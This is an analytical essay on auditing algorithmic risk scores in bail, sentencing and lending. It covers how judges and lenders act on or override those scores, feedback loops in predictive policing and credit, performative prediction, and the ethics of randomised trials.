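All 78 models agreed on nearly 70 percent of prisoners. For the rest, most of whom scored close to the cut-off, the result depended on which model the prison used. The share of prisoners affected could be larger, because the search did not find every acceptable model. Earlier studies of other data, including COMPAS records, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models disagreed less because each also had to keep error gaps small and could let rehabilitation lower a score but not raise it.

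The lowest-score rule gives all these prisoners the benefit of the doubt, and it had a higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models or picking one at random for each person. But its results depend on which models are in the pool. Adding a 79th model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so whoever assembles the pool influences how many people the rule flags. An auditor should insist that the prison choose the models before anyone sees the results. The equivalent rule for a lender would approve everyone whom at least one model approves, which could lead to many more defaults. Singh and Castillo recommend the lowest-score rule only for punitive decisions.

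Updating the models creates another kind of arbitrariness. If a prison retrains its models between two assessments, a prisoner's score may change even if he has not. A new model that gives less weight to drug treatment could also hide the progress of someone who has just completed it. To distinguish changes in the prisoner from changes in the model, the prison would have to score him with both the old and new models at each update.

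## How judges and lenders use the scores

A less discriminatory model makes decisions fairer only if people act on its scores. Judges can depart from a bail tool's recommendation, and lenders can make exceptions to a credit model or charge different prices to applicants it rates the same. An audit of the scores alone misses these decisions. The law review article *Judging Risk* argued that the debate over whether risk tools are accurate and unbiased had neglected how judges use them.

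Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people make better decisions with it. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next, because a tool can predict well but no better than judges do, and judges may ignore a tool that predicts better than they do.

### The state of the evidence

The tools predict outcomes, though some only weakly. In studies of sentencing tools with more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57, slightly better than chance, to 0.75. Few of those studies checked calibration. A separate review of 11 studies of pretrial tools found broadly similar accuracy across racial groups, although three studies reported lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that this research mostly tests for predictive parity, so comparing error rates might have shown larger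 racial disparities.

Whether tools predict better than people depends on the tool and the test. In one experiment by Dressel and Farid, volunteers who saw a few facts about each defendant predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. But they were told after every case whether they had been right, which judges aren't. In other experiments, volunteers without that feedback did considerably worse. Among studies of real judges, the algorithm outperformed the judges in the New York simulation, while Eli Ben-Michael and co-authors found that the PSA's recommendations had a higher false positive rate than the decisions judges made without it. These two results don't contradict each other, because the tools are very different.

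There is less evidence that people decide better with a tool. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. A meta-analysis of 22 field studies found that tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent, which would lower a rate of 40 percent to about 30 percent. However, the meta-analysis rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a tool is often trying to jail fewer people anyway, so a simple comparison of jail rates before and after adoption would count the whole drop as the tool's effect.

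### The randomised trial

Kosuke Imai and co-authors avoided that problem by running a randomised trial of the PSA, in which judges saw the assessment in some cases and not in others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Seeing it did not significantly change their false positive or false negative rates for reoffending, and this held across sex and race.

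The PSA's influence has to be measured by comparison with the other cases, not by the 70 percent, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. If half the cases were in each arm and about 30 percent of defendants had the outcome being measured, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points. For a racial group that made up a quarter of the cases, the difference would have to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection. The trial is therefore good evidence that the PSA didn't bring a dramatic improvement, but only weak evidence that it affected every group equally.

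Ben-Michael and co-authors published a further analysis of the trial in 2025. In March 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi called it the first field trial of its kind and cited no others.

### Bail in Kentucky

Practice can depart far from a tool's recommendations, as it did in Kentucky. In 2011 the state scored defendants from 0 to 24 on 12 questions and told judges only whether the result was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. That June a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

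Megan Stevenson was the first to study the law's effects. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. A forecast based on the scores and the text of the law would have been about nine times the actual increase.

The law changed how judges set bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that before the law passed, judges decided against money bail in only 32 percent of low- and moderate-risk cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares these cases with high-risk ones, for which the law recommended nothing, and finds that the law increased decisions without money bail by about half. Releases may have risen less because some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway.

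Judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011, so the recommendation itself seems to have affected their decisions. But some judges had probably ignored the levels until the law required them to look. Albright's 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* accounts for this and estimates that the recommendation alone increased the share without money bail by 30 to 40 percent among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Albright also looked at defendants with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors. A "low risk" label gave judges no new information about these defendants, yet the share without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

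Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges political cover. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can now blame the legislature. Without that cover, judges have a reason to be harsh because, as McKay notes, only lenient mistakes are visible.

The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In the 2024 version, which covers about 142,000 cases, it raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white people and 9.4 for Black people. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups similarly at these risk levels.

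Most of the racial difference arose between judges. When Albright's analysis let the response to the law vary by judge, the difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseload had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants responded 4.1 points less to the recommendation. This pattern is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so the reason judges differed is uncertain. The abstract of the 2025 revision doesn't mention race, so the finding on race deserves more caution than the overall effect.

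### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s and expected its prisons to fill with violent offenders serving longer terms. To make room, it adopted a risk assessment to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from prison and jail (*Assessing Risk*). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares people whose scores were just on either side of the cut-off for diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges were clearly paying attention to the score, though they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

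Stevenson and Doleac estimated the assessment's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after its adoption. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges had shortened sentences for people with low scores and lengthened them for people with high scores, without robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. They also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

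Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, the incarceration rate of young defendants rose by 4 points relative to older ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, it would have risen by 15 points if judges had fully complied with the tool. An auditor who treated every override as a failure would fault judges for decisions that kept many young people out of prison. If Virginia's stated value is that young people are less culpable, the overrides served it better than the tool did.

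Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, but they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. Disparities increased in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges there were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

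### When overrides help

Judges sometimes have information that the tool lacks. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or be rearrested. The study included only 62 judges, about six of them in the successful group, so these patterns are only suggestive. Still, a county that banned overrides would lose good overrides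 along with bad ones, and nobody yet has a reliable way to identify the good judges in advance.

### A gap that the scores do not contain

Suppose a county's tool scores 1,000 Greens and 1,000 Blues, and the two groups are identical on everything it measures. In each group, 700 people have a low score and a 10 percent chance of rearrest, and 300 have a high score and a 40 percent chance. The tool recommends release for everyone with a low score and jail for the rest. Judges override some recommendations, and they can't tell which people with the same score would be rearrested.

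| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, jailed anyway | 100 of 700 | 40 of 700 |
| High score, released anyway | 60 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Recommendations overridden | 16% | 16% |
| Jailed in total | 340 | 220 |
| False positive rate if judges obeyed the tool | 22% | 22% |
| False positive rate of the actual decisions | 29% | 18% |

The tool is calibrated and has equal error rates for Greens and Blues, so it would pass any test in the COMPAS dispute. Judges even override it equally often for both groups. But they mostly override it to jail Greens and release Blues, and Greens who would have stayed out of trouble are over 1.6 times as likely to go to jail as Blues who would have. The auditor has to count harsh and lenient overrides separately to see this.

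The table could look the same even if every judge treated Greens and Blues alike. Suppose one judge hears 800 of the Greens and 200 of the Blues and jails 38 percent of each group. A second judge hears the other 200 Greens and 800 Blues and jails 18 percent of each. Together they jail 340 Greens and 220 Blues, which matches the table. Training each judge to treat the groups alike would then achieve nothing, because both already do. The remedy would be to bring the two judges' standards closer together, as in Kentucky, where most of the racial difference arose between judges.

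To find the gap and its source, an auditor needs more than scores and later arrests:

- the score and recommendation that the judge saw at the time, since staff may have corrected them afterwards
- the decision, including any bail amount, and whether the defendant actually got out
- which judge decided the case, and how the court assigned it
- the judge's reason for each override, written down before the outcome was known

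The bail amount matters because a judge can follow a recommendation to release a defendant on bail and still set a sum the defendant can't pay. McKay describes a Kentucky defendant who spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay $7,500. If cases are randomly assigned to judges, the auditor can also adjust release rates for differences in the groups' underlying risk, using the method in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. A judge's written reasons for an exception are weaker evidence, because he may not know or admit why he made it, but an auditor can check whether the same reason leads to release as often for Greens as for Blues.

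### Approval, review and price

Lenders can also produce a gap after a fair score, and where to look for it depends on how they use the score.

| What the lender does | How a gap can arise between people with equal scores | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decides automatically | A separate rule refuses some applicants whatever their score | Every automatic rule, and the applications it stopped |
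| Has an employee review the file | Employees make more exceptions for one group, or one group waits longer | The reviewer, decision, reason and time taken |
| Sets a price | Staff or a second model charge one group more | The rate the score implies and the rate offered |

Earnest, the student lender that Massachusetts investigated, had both an automatic refusal rule and underwriters who could override the model.

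Pricing gaps are easy to miss because everyone gets a loan. Suppose a lender approves two borrowers with the same score for a $12,000 car loan over five years, one at 9 percent interest and the other at 11. The second borrower pays about $700 more. If the lender charged a whole group the higher rate, the group's adverse impact ratio for approvals would still be 1.

Human review sounds like a safeguard, and some researchers propose reserving it for the cases where a model is least certain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examined two versions under UK law. In "selective abstention", the system withholds an uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. In "selective friction", the person sees the prediction with a warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted chance p is:

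H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 when the predicted chance is 0 or 100 percent, and 1 when it is 50 percent. With a limit of 0.97, the system would intervene for anyone with a predicted chance between about 40 and 60 percent. That suits a tool that predicts the more likely outcome, but it would pick the wrong people for a lender that refuses anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of default. An applicant at that cut-off has an H of only 0.29 and would get no review, while someone with a 45 percent chance of default, whom the lender would refuse anyway, has an H of 0.99 and would get one. The lender would do better to review applications near its cut-off, or those with too little information for a reliable estimate.

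People with thin credit files are likely to face more reviews. Suppose a lender reviews 100 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another where thin files are common. Even if the reviewers are fair, a fifth of the people they review might give up while waiting. The lender would then lose 20 applicants from the first group and 60 from the second, and an audit of completed applications would not count them.

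In the UK, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding a prediction is harder to defend than flagging it with a warning, because withholding it sends some people through a separate, less consistent process and discards information that could have helped. But a loan officer who sees a warning beside a favourable prediction may refuse someone the model would have approved.

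Their argument rests on hypothetical cases, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether flags improve decisions. They cite Angelova and co-authors as evidence that most overrides by lenders are no better than random, but that study was about bail judges, and loan officers may do better or worse.

Human review can also be a formality. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 attaches safeguards, such as the right to contest a decision, to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". A firm may be able to avoid these safeguards by adding a person who approves whatever the model predicts. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the model's uncertainty, whether the system intervened, and whether and why the reviewer agreed. If an employee agrees with the model on 995 of 1,000 flagged files and spends less than a minute on each, the auditor has good reason to doubt that anyone reviewed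 them.

### Compared with what?

Once an auditor has measured the decisions, the verdict still depends on the comparison. Albright's 2024 figures allow at least three for Kentucky.

| Baseline | Finding |
|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | After the law, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail |
| Judges before the law | Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, both groups were better off, but white defendants gained almost twice as much |
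| Judges who follow every recommendation | The gap would have been 3.3 points |

The argument for measuring tools against perfect fairness is that institutions that promise equal treatment owe it even if they used to be worse. Knowing that judges were even harsher in 2010 doesn't help a Black defendant who is in jail because she can't pay. If a tool fails this standard, officials can't call its results equal. But that failure alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep the tool, because people deciding without it fail too, and some definitions of fairness conflict.

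Comparing a tool with earlier human practice shows officials whether adopting it would be an improvement. Stevenson and Doleac point out that higher scores for Black defendants do not necessarily make their sentences worse if judges were already sentencing them more harshly. For criminal justice, Sargeant and colleagues also use the unaided human decision as the baseline for judging whether an algorithm is justified. But if earlier practice was bad enough, a tool can pass this comparison and still leave a large disparity, as in a county that reduced a 20-point racial gap to 18 points. The auditor also has to separate the tool's effect from other changes, as the randomised trial did by comparing cases from the same period.

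Comparing the use of scores with the best available alternative is a stricter test than comparing it with past practice, and a more practical one than comparing it with perfection. The test resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative in a disparate impact claim. If court reminders would get as many people to their hearings as jailing those with high scores, the county can't defend the jailings by showing that its old system was worse.

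The 3.3-point gap assumes that Kentucky's judges would follow every recommendation, which nobody has observed. The law's actual effect on releases was about a ninth of what that assumption implied. Full compliance isn't an available alternative unless the state could make judges comply, and it may not be desirable, given what it would have done to young defendants in Virginia. An auditor should therefore estimate how people would respond to each alternative, preferably from a trial, and choose the baseline before seeing the results. Otherwise Kentucky could report that Black defendants were better off than before and leave out the gap that opened up.

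## How decisions change the data used to judge them

Judges and lenders create new records each time they act on a score, and auditors later use those records to judge the tool. A feedback effect is a change in people's behaviour or in the recorded data that is caused by the tool's own use. It can arise in three ways:

- A decision changes what officials record, as when closer supervision uncovers more violations.
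- A decision changes what the person does later, as when a week in jail costs someone a job.
- People adapt to the rule, as when borrowers move debt off their credit cards before they apply for a loan.

Feedback is harder to notice than missing outcomes because it can make data misleading without leaving a gap. Suppose a probation service assigns 100 people a high score and 100 a low score by tossing a coin, and 30 people in each group later break a rule. Officers visit high scorers every week and catch 24 of the 30. They visit low scorers once a month and catch 12. The records then show twice as many violations among high scorers. Although the score contains no information about who will break a rule, its AUC is 0.60, which is within the range of 0.57 to 0.75 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report for sentencing tools.

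### Patrols and the crime they find

Some predictive policing systems rank people, as Chicago's did, but the most common kind forecasts where crime will happen. Forecasts about places can still affect people's risk scores, because arrests made on the resulting patrols go into residents' criminal records, which bail and sentencing tools then use.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by the vendor PredPol on drug crime records from Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated how many drug users lived in each area by combining a national health survey with a computer-generated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents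 at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

In that result, the algorithm reproduced a bias in old records. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of observed crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent police, then used the enlarged records for the next day's forecast. The forecasts for targeted areas exceeded those for other areas by a growing margin.

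Critics objected that people also use drugs away from home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the loop would appear even if the map of drug use were wrong. That is correct, because the loop comes from the simulation's assumption that added patrols find 20 percent more crime. Because that figure is assumed, the simulation can't show how much more crime real patrols find.

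*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics of these feedback loops. In one example, a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in district A and 11 percent of the time in district B. Suppose a city splits its 1,000 monthly patrols evenly at first, then divides them each month in proportion to the crimes that officers found the month before.

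| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

The split in month 2 is right if the aim is to match patrols to crime. After that, the city mistakes the additional crimes found by B's extra patrols for more crime, so the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10 percent every month. Dividing the number of crimes found by the number of patrols would reveal the error, because the rates are still 10 and 11 percent.

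Ensign and colleagues' own model keeps all the old records. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. The city draws a ball to decide where to send an officer, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. They showed that if B's crime rate is even slightly higher, its share of the balls approaches 100 percent in the long run. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on luck and the starting records, and every split is equally likely when each district starts with one recorded crime.

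This can take a very long time, however. With rates of 10 and 11 percent and ten crimes on record in each district, B would typically need billions of recorded crimes to reach a 90 percent share. The loop works much faster if the software discards old data, as PredPol's does, or if crime rates differ more. In a simulation of two districts based on Oakland data, with 1 percent of the balls disappearing each round, the district with more crime ended up with virtually all the patrols, although its share of the crime justified only 57 percent of them.

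Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime if the reports don't depend on where police patrol. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 percent of patrols, close to the correct share of 57 percent.

To correct the data, they propose discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled places. If B gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, the city keeps 10 percent of the crimes found there and 90 percent of those found in A. That leaves 9.9 of B's 99 crimes and 9 of A's 10, which restores the true ratio of 11 to 10. This method assumes that a patrol is equally likely to detect a given crime in either district. If officers in B search twice as many people per patrol and find twice as many crimes, the corrected data will still overstate B's crime.

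The field evidence is weaker than the evidence from simulations. The Markup (2021) reported that predictive policing had received few independent reviews because the companies had not released their raw data. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, a random choice determined whether officers received an algorithm's or a human analyst's map of 20 small target areas. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and total arrests did not rise.

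This is evidence against the claim that predictive policing always makes arrests more biased, but it is a weak test for a runaway feedback loop. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft, which depend less on patrols than drug arrests do. Data from days using the algorithm's maps and days using the analysts' maps went into the same crime records, so a bias that built up over months would have affected both sets of maps. The analysts' maps may also have been biased from the start. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm they were evaluating.

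### The effects of detention

A decision can also change the person it concerns. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) uses the fact that courts in Philadelphia and Miami assign bail judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. One detains 400 defendants before trial, and 540 of the 1,000 are later convicted. The other detains 500, and 550 are convicted. If the judges affect convictions only through detention, the 100 extra detentions led to 10 extra convictions.

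With this approach, Dobbie and colleagues found that detention makes a conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty. They suggest that being in jail weakens a defendant's bargaining position. Detention reduced missed court dates and crime before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime, possibly because it postponed some offences instead of preventing them. They also found suggestive evidence that detention reduced formal employment and the receipt of some government benefits. Miller (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, states the employment finding more firmly and adds that earnings fell.

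These estimates apply to what Dobbie and Yang (2021) call "marginal" defendants, whom some judges would jail and others would release. They provide little evidence about people whom every judge would jail.

The extra convictions affect later audits because they raise defendants' future scores. A first misdemeanour conviction adds a point to each of the PSA's three scales. If two people behave identically but only one is detained and pleads guilty, the next judge will see a higher score for the one who was detained. An auditor who compares people with the same record will treat the conviction as a fact about the defendant, although the earlier detention helped to produce it.

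### When more lending lowers a group's scores

A loan changes a borrower's future scores too. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this effect. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If a borrower's chance of repaying is r, the expected change is:

75 × r − 150 × (1 − r)

The expected change in score is positive whenever r is above two thirds. The woman who wanted $12,000 for a car had a score of 640, and the lender estimated that she had a 92 percent chance of repaying. Repaying would raise her score to 715, above the lender's threshold of 680 for her next application, while defaulting would lower it to 490. On average, she would gain 57 points from the loan. In the model, a refusal leaves her score at 640. Liu and colleagues note that in reality a refusal may lower a score,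 but by much less than a default does.

A lender that refuses reliable applicants widens the gap between groups, because those applicants miss the chance to improve their scores. Approving too many applicants can also widen the gap.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Expected score change if approved | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | +52.5 | +10,500 |
| 200 | 75% | +18.75 | +3,750 |
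| 400 | 40% | −60 | −24,000 |
| 200 | 20% | −105 | −21,000 |

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment. It would approve only the first 200 people, and the group's average score would rise by 10.5 points. Approving the next 200 as well would increase that gain to 14.3 points but cost the lender money. If the lender had to match a larger group's 80 percent approval rate, it would approve 800 people in this group, and the group's average score would fall by 9.8 points. An audit that year would show equal approval rates, even though the group would apply with lower scores the next year.

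Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2003 credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used. When a bad loan cost the lender four times what a good one earned, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity, which approves the same share of reliable borrowers in each group, raised it about as much as maximising profit did. When the ratio was ten to one, none of the rules lowered the average.

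The result depends on the lender's estimates and on the assumption that repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points while defaulting lowers it by 150. If a default lowered the score by only 75 points, borrowers would gain on average from any loan they had more than an even chance of repaying. If the 400 people to whom the lender gave a 40 percent chance of repaying actually repaid 75 percent of the time, approving 800 applicants would raise the average score by 21.8 points instead of lowering it. Liu and colleagues find that fairness rules are more likely to help a group when lenders underestimate how reliably its members repay. The average score is also a narrow measure of welfare because it leaves out any benefit the borrower got from having the car.

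### Accurate predictions with bad results

Applicants can also change the facts behind their scores. For example, the woman with the car loan could raise her score by lowering her card balances. Paying off the debt would probably make her a safer borrower. But her score would rise just as much if she replaced the debt with a loan from a relative, which doesn't appear in credit bureau records, even though she would still owe the money. Once enough applicants hide debt this way, low balances predict repayment less well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

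Juan Perdomo and co-authors developed a more general theory in 2020. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the theory as Goodhart's law under a new name. The theory also covers traffic forecasts that congest a quiet road by sending drivers onto it.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains its two main concepts. Let D(θ) be the data that appear when an institution uses model θ.

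- A model is performatively stable if no other model would make smaller errors on D(θ), the data that this model produced.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest errors when each model is tested on the data that it would itself produce.

An auditor can check a model's stability with ordinary records, but checking its optimality is much harder because those records generally don't show what would have happened under another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

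Suppose 40 percent of a county's defendants miss court without a reminder and 20 percent miss it with one. The county sends reminders to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30 percent. Under this policy, no single prediction applied to everyone can be accurate. If the tool predicts 40 percent, everyone gets a reminder and only 20 percent miss court, so the tool seems to overpredict. If the county then retrains it on the new records, the prediction drops to 20 percent, the reminders stop, and 40 percent miss court again.

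The county could get a nearly calibrated tool by predicting 30 percent for a random half of defendants and 29.9 percent for the other half. Only the first half would get reminders, and 30 percent of all defendants would miss court, which is very close to the average prediction. But there would be 300 missed hearings per 1,000 defendants, compared with 200 if the tool wrongly predicted 40 percent for everyone and they all got reminders.

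Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find predictions that are calibrated in this sense, however people respond to them. He also proved that such predictions can have the largest errors of any available. In his example, the event happens almost exactly as often as the forecast says, so a forecast near 50 percent makes the outcome hard to predict, while forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are both far more accurate. But if the event is default, a forecast of 100 percent leads almost everyone to default. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that developers can instead train a model to produce good outcomes. They then have to say which outcomes are good, and the auditor can use their answer as a criterion.

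### Audit designs that allow for feedback

An audit of a tool that changes its own data should have an expiry date. The institution should also repeat the audit after retraining the model, moving a threshold, changing what happens to people with high scores, or publishing the rule. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes classifying models by how strongly they change their surroundings and how serious the changes are. A regulator could use this classification to decide which tools need the most frequent audits.

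*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to treating feedback as a technical problem with a stable solution, and calls for continuous institutional engagement instead. Officials do need to keep paying attention, but that isn't enough. The probation service with the coin-toss scores could review its records every year and find the scores confirmed every time, so it would need different data to detect the problem.

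| What changes | How it can mislead an auditor | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| What officials record | High scores seem right because officials look harder | Outcomes recorded independently of the score |
| What the person does later | Effective help makes a correct prediction look wrong | Random variation in the help, among people with the same score |
| How people adapt | A model passes at launch and fails later | New tests on recent applicants, and sites that still use the old rule |

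The probation service could get independent outcome data by checking a random sample of people on probation equally often, whatever their scores. Lum and Isaac likewise used a health survey because its choice of people to interview did not depend on where police patrolled.

Randomly varying a decision lets an auditor measure the accuracy of a prediction separately from the effect of acting on it. For example, a county could send reminders to a random half of the defendants with a predicted 40 percent risk of missing court. If 40 percent of those without reminders and 20 percent of those with reminders missed court, the auditor would learn that the prediction was right and that reminders work.

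Comparison sites are useful when an institution can't randomise. Suppose missed hearings fall from 20 to 17 percent in a county that adopts a tool, and from 21 to 19 percent in a neighbouring county that doesn't. The first county improves by only one percentage point more than the second, and even that difference may not be due to the tool. Liu and colleagues warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that jurisdictions often adopt risk tools alongside other reforms, such as changes in how prosecutors work.

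The experiment also has to keep separate data for each version and run long enough for each version's decisions to affect its data. To test for a feedback loop in policing, a city could randomly assign whole districts to different forecasting methods for a year and update each method only with records from the districts that use it. This makes the sample smaller, because 20 districts provide only 20 units to compare, however many patrols they have.

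### The ethics of randomising release and credit

Randomising reminders or access to an adviser is easy to justify, especially if there aren't enough for everyone. The same paper by Liu and colleagues describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Randomising whether officials see a score is also relatively mild, because they still make the decision. But such a trial can fail to show what the advice would achieve, because officials may ignore it. Most caseworkers did so in a large pilot that randomised their access to recommendations about job programmes.

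Jailing defendants at random before trial to improve a data set would be indefensible. They are legally innocent, and evidence from Philadelphia and Miami suggests that some would plead guilty because they were in jail. Randomly releasing defendants whom a judge would have jailed is easier to defend, since it gives them more freedom. But it may endanger victims, who never agreed to take part.

Supporters of trials can answer that chance already affects who goes to jail, because the outcome for a borderline defendant depends partly on which judge hears the case, even in a county that never studies the results. That chance variation is a good reason to analyse existing differences between judges before randomising any decisions. If that evidence is insufficient, a county could randomly release some borderline defendants who would otherwise be jailed, without jailing anyone who would otherwise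 be released. The county would learn nothing about defendants whom every judge jails, but an experiment on them would also carry the greatest risk to others.

Lenders can experiment with less harm to people, because applicants can decline and the lender bears much of the loss. The invented lender described earlier approved 200 people below its threshold, and 14 defaulted. With Liu, Dean and colleagues' figures, the 186 who repaid would gain 75 credit score points each and the 14 would lose 150, for an average gain of 59 points. That average gain does not help the 14, who got their loans only because of the experiment. The lender should tell applicants about the risk and exclude anyone whose expected score change is negative. It could also promise not to report defaults to the credit bureaus, but borrowers with less to lose might default more often, and the trial would no longer measure the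 risk of an ordinary loan.
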